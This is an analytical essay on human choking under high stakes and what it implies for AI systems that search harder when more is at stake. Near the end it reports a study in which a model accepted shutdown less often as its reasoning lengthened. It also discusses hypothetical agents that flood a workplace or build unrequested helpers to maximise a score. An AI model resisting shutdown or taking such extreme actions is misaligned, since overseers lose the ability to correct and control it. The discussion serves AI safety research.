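The researchers had expected high pay to hurt creativity and skilled movement but not concentration. Yet people did worse with high pay at both concentration games, Simon and Recall, though not significantly so at Recall. The researchers also described the experiment to 60 other people, who wrongly predicted that scores at Simon and Packing Quarters would rise with pay.

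### Adding numbers and pressing keys

The second experiment took place at MIT with 24 students near the end of a semester, when students tend to be short of money. In one task, they had four minutes to work through up to 20 tables of 12 numbers, finding the two numbers in each table that added up to exactly 10. In the other, they had four minutes to alternate between two keys as many times as they could.

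Each student did both tasks unpaid, then once for low pay and once for high pay. Half of the students started with low pay and half with high pay. In the low-pay round, students earned nothing for solving fewer than 10 tables, $15 for solving 10, and $1.50 for each further table, up to $30. Key pressing also paid $15 to $30, starting at 600 alternations. In the high-pay round, all payments were ten times larger, so a student could earn up to $300 on each task.

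The larger prizes improved key pressing but made adding worse. Students won a significantly smaller share of the possible money for adding (p = 0.014), and the drop in the share of students who reached 10 tables was almost significant (p = 0.056). Carpenter and Benscheidt (2019) report in *Advanced Counter-Biasing* that 71% of these students won a smaller share of the adding money at high stakes than at low stakes.

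Key pressing is the main exception that Ariely and colleagues concede. They conclude that higher pay is likely to improve performance on tasks that require only effort, but worsens performance on tasks with a mental component once it passes a certain level. A comparison of two tasks among 24 students is weak evidence for such a general rule, but it does show that the same students tried harder for more money.

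### Anagrams in front of an audience

The third experiment, with 39 people at the University of Chicago, kept pay at 33 cents per anagram and varied whether others were watching. Participants had a minute to solve three anagrams in each round. In 10 of the 26 rounds, everyone worked privately. In the other 16, one person stood up and tried to solve the anagrams from a large sheet while the others watched. People solved 1.16 anagrams per round in private and 0.67 in public (p = 0.003), with no sign of a difference between men and women.

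Ariely and colleagues attribute the worse performance to too much motivation, since people want to look clever in front of others. But standing beside an experimenter while seven people watch also makes it harder to concentrate, even for someone who doesn't care what they think. The experiment is good evidence that an audience can hurt performance, but only indirect evidence about the effect of very high pay.

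### What goes wrong under pressure

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for choking, which differ in what they imply about deliberation. One is that worry takes up working memory, the limited store people use to hold and combine information while they think. Someone under pressure may then spend as long on a problem but do less useful thinking. Carpenter and Benscheidt give the example of checking whether 6.34 and 4.56 add up to 10. A distracted person may see that the last digits, 4 and 6, make 10 and accept the pair, although the sum is 10.90.

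Beilock and Carr (2005) tested this explanation with arithmetic problems. Pressure hurt only people with a lot of working memory, and only on the problems that required the most of it. This fits the explanation, because those people normally do well by using capacity that worry takes up. People with less working memory presumably rely more on shortcuts, which worry doesn't disrupt.

Carpenter and Benscheidt put pressure into a formula. A person's chance of succeeding is

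e / (e + μ + pV)

where e is effort, μ stands for luck, V is the prize and p is how strongly the person feels pressure, from 0 to 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that μ is 2 and that raising the prize from 5 to 50 doubles a person's effort from 10 to 20. If she feels no pressure, her chance of success rises from 83% to 91%. If p is 0.1, it falls from 80% to 74%, even though she tries twice as hard. The cost-benefit model in the first section couldn't produce this result. In Carpenter and Benscheidt's full model, pressure also makes effort more costly, so a person who is very sensitive to it may try less as well.

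They tested one implication with 199 students at Middlebury College, who did the MIT adding task for $5 and for $50. A random half would receive any high-stakes winnings immediately and the rest two months later. A delayed prize should feel smaller to impatient people and so put less pressure on them. Among students paid immediately, 49% solved fewer tables at high stakes than at low stakes, and delaying payment lowered that share by about 14 percentage points (p = 0.05). The delay mainly helped students whose questionnaire answers suggested that they gave extra weight to immediate rewards. This is some evidence that a prize that feels large can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that worry is the reason.

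#### Attention to a practiced movement

A different explanation is that pressure makes people pay attention to movements they normally perform automatically. A man who can carry a full cup of coffee across a room without thinking may spill it when he starts watching his hand. On this account, high stakes make people deliberate more, but the deliberation disrupts movements that work better without it.

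This may be why skilled athletes choke. In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues (2021) calculate that American football kickers made 75% of field goals from 40 to 55 yards, but 66% when a kick in the last two minutes would tie or win the game. Late kicks may differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these figures what caused the drop.

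Smoulder and colleagues had much more control in their own experiment, in which three monkeys moved a cursor quickly to a target and held it there. Before each attempt, a symbol or color showed whether success would earn a small, medium, large or "jackpot" reward. The jackpot was ten times the medium reward and was offered in only 5% of attempts. All three monkeys succeeded more often for large rewards than for small ones, by 8 to 25 percentage points. Their success rates were lower for the jackpot than for large rewards, by 25, 10 and 17 points.

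The monkeys seem to have been too careful. As the reward grew, they covered less of the distance in their initial fast movement and took longer over the final approach. For the jackpot, they more often stopped short of the target or ran out of time. Running out of time can't fully explain the worse performance, because one monkey also did worse for jackpots in a task with a generous time limit. Smoulder and colleagues think this caution fits the attention explanation best, because a monkey that monitors its movement closely would depend more on what it sees and slow down. That inference is indirect, since monkeys can't report what they were attending to.

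The reward had to be both large and rare to hurt performance. In tests with one of the monkeys, success fell by about 4 points for a rare reward of ordinary size, and by about 5 for a jackpot that came up as often as the other rewards. Neither drop was statistically significant. If people respond similarly, a surgeon who often operates with a life at stake may be less likely to choke than someone who faces one enormous prize.

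#### Too much arousal

In 1908, Yerkes and Dodson found that animals learned to avoid part of a cage fastest when the electric shocks there were of medium strength. Under the rule named after them, performance improves with arousal up to some level and then gets worse. Arousal also tends to narrow attention, so very high stakes should make people act faster and consider fewer things.

*Choking under pressure*, a 2015 review by Yu, describes a test by Mobbs and colleagues in which people played a game similar to Pac-Man, chasing prey worth either 50 pence or 5 pounds. They caught the valuable prey less often and made more wrong moves. Performance dropped more in people with more activity in the midbrain, a region involved in motivation. The monkeys also showed signs of excess arousal, starting to move before the signal more often when the jackpot was at stake. They were impulsive before the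 movement but overcautious during it, which suggests that no single explanation accounts for all of these results.

The arousal theory is hard to test because the best level of arousal can differ for every task. Ariely and colleagues suggest that concentration games may have a higher best level than the others, and that 400 rupees may have pushed people past even that. If scores had risen instead, one could have used the same theory to explain the rise, by assuming that people were still below their best level.

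#### Fear of losing the prize

In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives*, Chib, De Martino and colleagues (2012) propose that people who see a $100 prize start to think of it as theirs, and then fear losing it when they begin the task.

In their experiment, 18 people learned to move a virtual weight on a spring to a target within two seconds. They practiced 500 times and came back the next day to play for prizes of $0 to $100, with one attempt chosen at random for payment. On hard attempts, set so that each person would normally succeed 60% of the time, performance first rose and then fell as the prize increased. It didn't fall this way on easy attempts.

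Chib and colleagues measured how much people disliked losses by offering them coin flips. The typical person gave a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain. Among 32 people, those who disliked losses more had larger drops in performance for big prizes (a correlation of 0.53). A general dislike of risk didn't predict these drops. Brain scans of the original 18 people were consistent with this pattern. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, was higher for larger prizes when people first saw the prize, but lower for larger prizes while they moved.

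A later study, *Reappraisal of incentives ameliorates choking under pressure*, found no significant relationship between dislike of losses and choking (p = 0.36), which casts some doubt on this explanation. The theory is also little help in predicting deliberation, because fear of losing a prize might distract someone from a reasoning problem or might equally make her check her answer again.

Chib and colleagues' experiment, like those with the monkeys and the Pac-Man game, tested quick movements. *Under pressure*, a review of research on humans and other species, identifies both skilled movement and working memory as vulnerable. But the movement experiments are not evidence that people reason badly when a lot is at stake.

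### Has anyone repeated the results?

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Indian experiment with the same games and comparable stakes. The MIT adding task has had at least two large follow-ups, and neither found a significant average decline in performance.

Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, paid students at three Chilean universities to solve tables. They could earn about $13 for solving 10 tables at low pay and $133 at high pay, plus a bonus for each further table. The 144 students in the basic version solved 6.2 tables at low pay and 5.8 at high pay, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

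Another 65 students could practice for up to 20 minutes first, and they improved from 6.3 tables to 6.8 when the pay rose. Macera also recruited 84 students with a flyer that asked whether they were fast at adding, and they improved from 7.4 tables to 8.3. Both improvements were significant. This makes the MIT result more puzzling, since MIT students are presumably good at adding too.

In Carpenter and Benscheidt's experiment, students averaged 7.5 tables at low stakes and 8.2 at high stakes (p = 0.01). But those averages include students who knew they would wait two months for any high-stakes winnings. If the delay helped them, as the researchers believe, the result for immediate payment was less favorable.

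Both studies emphasize how many individuals did worse at high stakes, 50% in Macera's basic version and 42% in Carpenter and Benscheidt's. These figures are very weak evidence that high pay hurt performance, because scores vary from round to round anyway. A student who solves seven tables on average will sometimes solve five and sometimes nine, so nearly half of the students would do worse in the high-pay round even if pay had no effect on anyone. To find out who chokes, researchers would have to test the same people several times at each level of pay. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups, such as students paid immediately and students paid later, don't have this problem.

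Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, ran a similar test in Denmark and registered their analysis in advance. Their 149 participants spent ten minutes on the adding task and ten on anagrams, earning either 2 or 10 kroner (about 26 cents or 1.30 euros) for each correct answer. On average, they solved 22.5 of the 100 problems. The better-paid group solved about two more than the other, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). Participants in that group also reported no more effort and no less focus, although the questions about focus were not very reliable.

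This is evidence against a large effect in either direction from a fivefold raise. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz say their sample could identify a correlation of 0.161 between pay and performance, but that is the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant. If the true correlation were that size, they would miss it about half the time. The experiment also doesn't test very high pay, since the most successful participant earned 63 euros.

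Earlier experiments with high and low rewards also produced conflicting results. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz describe two that used the same IQ-like test. In Israel, people who earned 1 or 3 shekels per answer did better than people who earned a tenth of a shekel or nothing. In Germany, people who earned 1 cent did better than people who earned 50 cents. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz worry that journals have been less willing to publish experiments in which the size of the reward made no difference.

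The Nairobi experiment is the most important evidence against a general rule that very high pay makes people think worse. The prize was more than a month's income, but Enke and colleagues found no significant decline in performance on any of their six tasks. One possible reason is that the Nairobi students had more time than they needed, while the MIT students had four minutes and the villagers had either a time limit or a fixed number of attempts. Someone who panics briefly can recover if she has plenty of time left. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the time limit and the stakes together.

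The Indian result is strong evidence that very high pay hurt those villagers' overall performance in those games, but much weaker evidence about other people and tasks. The follow-ups suggest that the decline in adding performance at MIT was at least partly due to chance or to something particular about that experiment.

### Three failures that look the same

Worse performance in choking experiments does not by itself show that high stakes make people search less, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. A person could also search as much as before but carry out the task badly, or search more and gain nothing.

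Suppose a student solves eight tables for low pay and six for high pay. We can't tell from her scores alone why she did worse for high pay. Each table contains 66 possible pairs of numbers, and she may have given up on the hard tables after trying only a few. She may have tried as many pairs as she did for low pay but made mistakes in adding them up. Or she may have found the right pairs quickly but checked each one three times, until the four minutes ran out.

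The Indian experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Nobody recorded how many arrangements people tried in Packing Quarters, the game with the steepest decline. Some villagers may also have put in less effort because they doubted that the researchers would pay them so much. Games such as Labyrinth and Dart Ball involved hardly any searching, so low scores in them don't show whether people searched less.

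The MIT students improved at key pressing, so it's unlikely that they did worse at adding because they didn't care. Pressure could still have narrowed their search. Macera recorded how long students spent on each of the first three tables, and in the basic version the average was about 33 seconds at low pay and 34 at high pay. That gives no sign they searched less, though time is only a rough measure of how many pairs they examined.

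Choking experiments show most clearly that very high pay can make people carry out a task badly. Chib and colleagues' participants could see the target and had practiced reaching it hundreds of times, so they didn't fail because they couldn't find a solution. The monkeys also knew where to go, and they took longer to get there when the jackpot was at stake.

Choking means performing worse, so people who search more for no benefit aren't choking. The students in Nairobi come closest to this pattern, since they spent longer on every task but clearly improved on only one. To show that high pay makes people search less, an experimenter would have to record what they examine. One way would be to offer a month's income in the maze where players pay for each look ahead.

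## What the human evidence implies for AI systems with more at stake

People who worry about powerful AI systems often argue that such a system could reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. In *Edge instantiation*, a text he last edited in 2016 for the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that strong optimization would normally lead to this. For most utility functions (rules for scoring outcomes) that people might write down or teach an agent, he expects the highest-scoring outcome to be a "weird extreme".

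One of Yudkowsky's examples is Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. A given amount of matter yields the most smiling faces when each face is as small as possible, so the highest-scoring outcome is a universe full of microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extremes.

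In another example, an agent has to fill a cauldron with water. If more water always scores higher, it floods the workplace. Suppose the designers instead give a score of 1 to any outcome with at least four buckets of water in the cauldron, and 0 to everything else. Pouring in four buckets might then have a 99.9% chance of success. But the agent could raise this to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or someone removes water. The agent builds them because that raises its average score.

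One objection is that no real system can examine every possible plan, because that would take too much time and computing power. A sensible system will stop at a plan that is good enough, which will probably be an ordinary one. Yudkowsky partly answers this by pointing out that flooding the room is good enough too. If any part of the process that generates plans happens to favor flooding, an agent that accepts any good-enough plan may choose it. This shows that a limited search can end at an extreme plan, but not that it often will.

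The sensible amount of search also depends on the stakes. The helpers add 0.09 percentage points to the chance of success. If a full cauldron is worth $100, the helpers are worth 9 cents, and the agent shouldn't spend time thinking of them, let alone building them. If a full cauldron is worth $1 million, the helpers are worth $900. So an agent that behaves normally at low stakes might do something strange at high stakes, and a low-stakes test wouldn't reveal it.

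### Three claims with very different support

This answer combines three claims, and it needs all of them:

- higher stakes make a system search more;
- more search turns up more unusual solutions;
- the system then chooses an unusual solution over an ordinary one.

The experiments on people mostly support the claim about the amount of search, but the size of the effect varies widely. The students in Nairobi spent only 39% longer on a question for a bonus a hundred times as large, while people drawing cards or looking ahead in a maze searched three or four times as much after far smaller changes in incentives. The large responses came from tasks in which one more step was easy and people knew what to do with the result. An AI system that can easily generate and test another plan is probably more like the people drawing cards than the students in Nairobi.

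The claim that more search turns up unusual solutions has much less support. People with money at stake took longer to abandon a familiar method for a new one, and they explored less when failed attempts cost them money. An AI system that tests its plans in a simulation loses very little when one fails, so it has less reason to limit its exploration, but this doesn't apply to a system that can only learn by acting in the world.

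The human results mostly go against the claim that people choose unusual solutions when more is at stake. Higher pay usually made people's answers more alike, and it more often made people cautious about gambles than bold. But caution can also lead to extreme behavior, as when a man arrives at the airport nine hours before his flight or the agent builds helpers to refill a full cauldron.

People also have reasons unrelated to their pay to reject a strange plan. Someone who earns a bonus for filling a cauldron still doesn't want to flood the building. Whether an AI system would reject a plan that floods the building depends on what its scoring rule includes, and experiments on people can't show whether it would.

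### The best of many draws

If higher stakes make a system search more, it tends to find more extreme solutions. Suppose solution quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a system draws solutions at random and keeps the best one. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above it, and only about one solution in 1,700 is that good.

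If one standard deviation of quality is worth S and each draw costs c, the system should choose the number of draws, n, that maximizes

S·m(n) − c·n

where m(n) is the expected best of n draws. The next draw beats all the previous ones with probability 1/(n + 1). When it does, the size of the improvement shrinks only slowly as n grows. The value of another draw therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the best number of draws grows almost in proportion to the stakes. For large n, it satisfies roughly n·√(2 ln n) = S/c.

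The table assumes that each draw costs 1 cent.

| Value of one standard deviation | Draws worth paying for | Average quality of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 10 | 1.54 |
| $2 | about 74 | 2.40 |
| $20 | about 600 | 3.09 |
| $200 | about 5,100 | 3.68 |

Here, every tenfold increase in the prize multiplies the amount of search by seven or eight, whereas in the cost-benefit model of a question with one right answer, it added a fixed number of seconds. So the weak response in Nairobi, where all but one of the questions had a single right answer, is a poor guide to how much search would be worthwhile when designing a drug or a business plan.

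The table also gives some reason to doubt that high stakes lead to extremes. A thousandfold increase in the stakes justifies about 500 times as much searching, but the result is only 2.4 times as far above the mean.

Both patterns depend on quality following a bell curve. If quality is instead spread evenly up to a fixed maximum, like the prices of washing machines, the best number of draws grows only with the square root of the stakes. If exceptional solutions are more common than under a bell curve, the best number of draws can grow faster than the stakes. For example, if solutions twice as good are only four times as rare, that number grows with the square of the stakes.

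Sampling more answers from a language model seems to keep helping for a while. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that Brown and colleagues found performance rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. As long as that pattern holds, the number of samples worth drawing grows in proportion to the stakes. It can't hold indefinitely where performance means the share of problems solved, because that share can't pass 100%.

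A high-scoring solution can still be a good one. Suppose the score is the true value of a solution plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then, on average, half of the top-scoring solution's lead over the mean score comes from its true value, however many solutions are compared. The true value of the top scorer is on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean when there are 10 solutions and 2.29 above it when there are 1,000, so under these assumptions more search finds better solutions.

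Edge instantiation also requires that the highest scores come with some harm that the score leaves out, as with the tiny smiley faces. The worry is therefore strongest when designers have left out something important and extra search can exploit the omission, and much weaker when the score is just noisy.

### How far the analogy with people holds

Some of the reasons higher stakes don't help people may not apply to machines. Nobody has found a clear equivalent in AI systems of getting tired or choking under pressure. Machines may also have skills that people lack. For example, a system that already knows how to combine probabilities doesn't have the problem that probably held back the students in Nairobi. This suggests that an AI system would gain more from extra search than people do.

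But it is less clear that higher stakes would make the system search more in the first place. Suppose an agent expects 6 points from plan A and 5 from plan B. If the designers multiply every reward by 1,000, it expects 6,000 from A and 5,000 from B, so A is still better by the same ratio. The same is true of complete policies (rules for what to do in every situation), so the best policy does not change if the system simply maximizes its average reward. Unlike many people, such a system is not risk-averse with large sums.

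If a system has to pay for computation and the price stays the same, multiplying its rewards gives it a reason to search further.

The same goes for any other penalty. If the designers multiply the reward for a full cauldron by 1,000 but leave the penalty for water damage unchanged, the penalty shrinks to a thousandth of its former size relative to the reward. The higher stakes might then lead the agent to an extreme solution, such as flooding the workplace, even if it searches no further than before, because the reward now outweighs everything else in the score.

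#### Who decides how much to search

Developers and users largely decide how much computation current language models use to answer a question. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes this computation as something they can control. It can include the number of answers sampled, the number of reasoning steps, search depth, rounds of checking and the use of outside tools.

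*Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that let users choose a level of thinking effort. A higher level typically means more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The paper also reports that raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. With higher effort, GLM-5.3's score on a coding test rose from 31.4% to 34.5%, and it used about 1.5 times as many tokens.

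The effort setting doesn't always have much effect. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher effort often raises the cost of thinking while improving accuracy only slightly. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models reasoned at about the same length on arithmetic problems at every effort level. The paper interprets the setting as an upper limit on reasoning, with training largely determining how much each problem gets.

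The simplest way for higher stakes to increase an AI system's search is for a user with an important problem to choose the highest setting. This works even if the model itself doesn't respond to the problem's importance.

### Telling a language model that more is at stake

Several groups have tested whether models respond to stakes on their own. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) is the closest copy of the experiments on people. It gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort. One was the MIT adding task, with 16 numbers instead of 12. The prompt either promised 50 cents for each correct answer or said there was no payment.

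Models got 68.6% of the answers right with the promise and 68.1% without it. Each figure comes from 3,680 answers, so an average benefit of more than about three points is unlikely. (Some of the p-values in the paper are above 1, which is impossible, but the percentages lead to the same conclusion.)

This is good evidence that a small promised payment doesn't improve accuracy on such tasks, but weaker evidence about how much the models reasoned. Belotti and colleagues set the reasoning effort to high wherever they could and limited each response to 2,048 tokens, so the models had little room to reason more. Four of the tasks were also so easy that models got at least 90% right without a promised payment.

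Reasoning models reason at much greater length on some questions than on others, so they could in principle reason longer when more is at stake. Belotti and colleagues' explanation of the result therefore can't be true in general. They say that models have "no effort margin to adjust" because every question triggers a fixed process.

Promising models a larger reward affected which task they chose, but did not reliably affect how well they did it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on 1,305 small tasks. When offered two tasks and promised $1,000 for completing one of them, the models picked that one 81% of the time, compared with 50% without the promise. When the models were given a single task, the same promise had mixed effects on effort and quality.

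Threatening a financial loss worked better and made the answers consistently longer. Telling the models that the task was meaningless or that trying was futile made their answers shorter and worse. So a few words about what is at stake can change how much these models write. But they don't reason before they answer, so longer answers aren't good evidence of more deliberation. Another language model also judged the effort and the quality.

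#### An exam with a shared budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested seven reasoning models in a setting where the stakes should clearly matter. The models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 math questions with a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam, so tokens used on one question were unavailable for the others. The models could see how many points each question was worth, and the prompt told them to maximize their total score.

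In one version, the researchers randomly assigned each question between 1 and 15 points. A model that used its budget well would usually reason more about questions worth more points, but the models barely did. The correlation between a question's points and the amount of reasoning it received was 0.00 in the shortest exams, 0.04 in the mid-length ones and 0.11 in the longest.

The order of the questions mattered much more. Models mostly worked through the exam from top to bottom and reasoned less about later questions, with a correlation of −0.48 in the longest exams. In those exams, the five smaller models didn't reason at all about 51% of the questions. Models reasoned somewhat more about harder questions, but this effect weakened as the exams got longer. When told to plan how to use the budget, models spread their reasoning more evenly but didn't direct it to the valuable questions.

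People seem to allocate effort better than the models do, since Kahneman and Peavler's participants remembered far more of the nouns that paid more. The models may have neglected the last questions because they had already spent most of the budget, which is a simpler explanation than fatigue.

Most of the models in this experiment are small or fairly old, but the two versions of DeepSeek-V4 are newer and weren't much more sensitive to points. The researchers also had to estimate which question each passage of reasoning was about.

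#### Less reasoning at high stakes

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work in human-AI task allocation*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) found less reasoning when the stakes were higher. In their experiment, 600 people and 21 language models acted as managers and assigned projects to either a human worker or an AI system. The researchers specified how accurate the human and the AI were expected to be, how much the human would enjoy the work, and whether the stakes were low, medium or high.

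The researchers could count reasoning tokens for ten of the models. Nine used fewer tokens at high stakes than at low stakes, and only Gemini 4 used more. The researchers hadn't committed to this exploratory analysis in advance, but the result is fairly consistent across the models.

The likely reason is that high stakes made the decision easier. All ten models reasoned more when the human's enjoyment favored the worse worker. A manager has to weigh accuracy against enjoyment when stakes are low, but at high stakes accuracy matters so much more that there is little to weigh. People also decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the result doesn't show that models are careless when a lot is at stake.

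The models' choices responded to the stakes more strongly than people's did. People acted as if one point of accuracy was worth about 3 points of the worker's enjoyment at low stakes and about 6 at high stakes. For the typical model, this figure rose by about 18 points, compared with about 3 for people. At high stakes, five of the models never gave up any accuracy for the worker's enjoyment.

This resembles Russell's point about unconstrained features, since the models stopped giving weight to one thing because another mattered more. They did so with only two options to choose from, and most of them reasoned less. So raising the stakes can make a model's choices more one-sided without any more search. One-sided choices may be sensible if the project is, say, checking the brakes on a train, so this isn't evidence that the models chose badly.

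#### Training a model to weigh the cost

Models respond weakly to points, perhaps because they have had little practice with them. If every problem in training is worth the same, a model can learn how much reasoning a hard problem needs, but not that a more valuable problem deserves more reasoning.

Developers could change this. Fan and colleagues describe methods that control the length of reasoning or adapt it to the problem's difficulty. One newer method, ROI-Reasoning, trains a model to decide which questions to solve and which to skip under a fixed total budget.

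Current models seem to respond weakly, if at all, to higher stakes, but this is poor evidence about future models because training could create the response. Suppose a developer trains a model to maximize the value of its answers minus a penalty for each token. If the value of a right answer varies from problem to problem and the model can see that value, the best policy is to reason longer when more is at stake. Developers have a commercial reason to train models this way, since customers pay for reasoning tokens and don't want to waste them on trivial questions.

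### Whether longer reasoning reaches extremes

More reasoning often helps, as the scores at higher effort settings show. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where it lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer.

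In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of real students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

The researchers used two methods. They varied how much reasoning they asked for, and they also sampled five answers to each question and compared the longest with the shortest. The second method found larger declines, such as a fall from 70% to 30% for the model DeepSeek R1 when there were five distracting statements, but it is much less convincing. A model may write more because it is stuck, just as people linger on questions they can't answer, so this comparison probably exaggerates the harm.

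Gema and colleagues also found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and some models did better on the tasks designed to mislead them when they reasoned longer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

In the longest answers to logic puzzles, models often tried every possible arrangement and kept doubting deductions they had already made. This search was broader in one sense, but it was almost the opposite of edge instantiation, in which an agent finds an extreme solution that scores very well by its own rule, such as covering the universe in smiley faces. These models got worse at their assigned task. If longer search often went wrong in this way, a system with more at stake might make more mistakes without getting better at finding extreme solutions.

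A result closer to the original worry comes from Gema and colleagues, who asked models whether they would accept being switched off, for example because a better assistant was available. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it barely changed.

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason to test models with long reasoning as well as short, as Gema and colleagues recommend. But they singled out this task because its trend was clear, and most of their other safety tests showed flat or inconsistent results. The model also chose between two prepared answers rather than searching for a plan, so the change is weak evidence of whether it would find or carry out an extreme plan.
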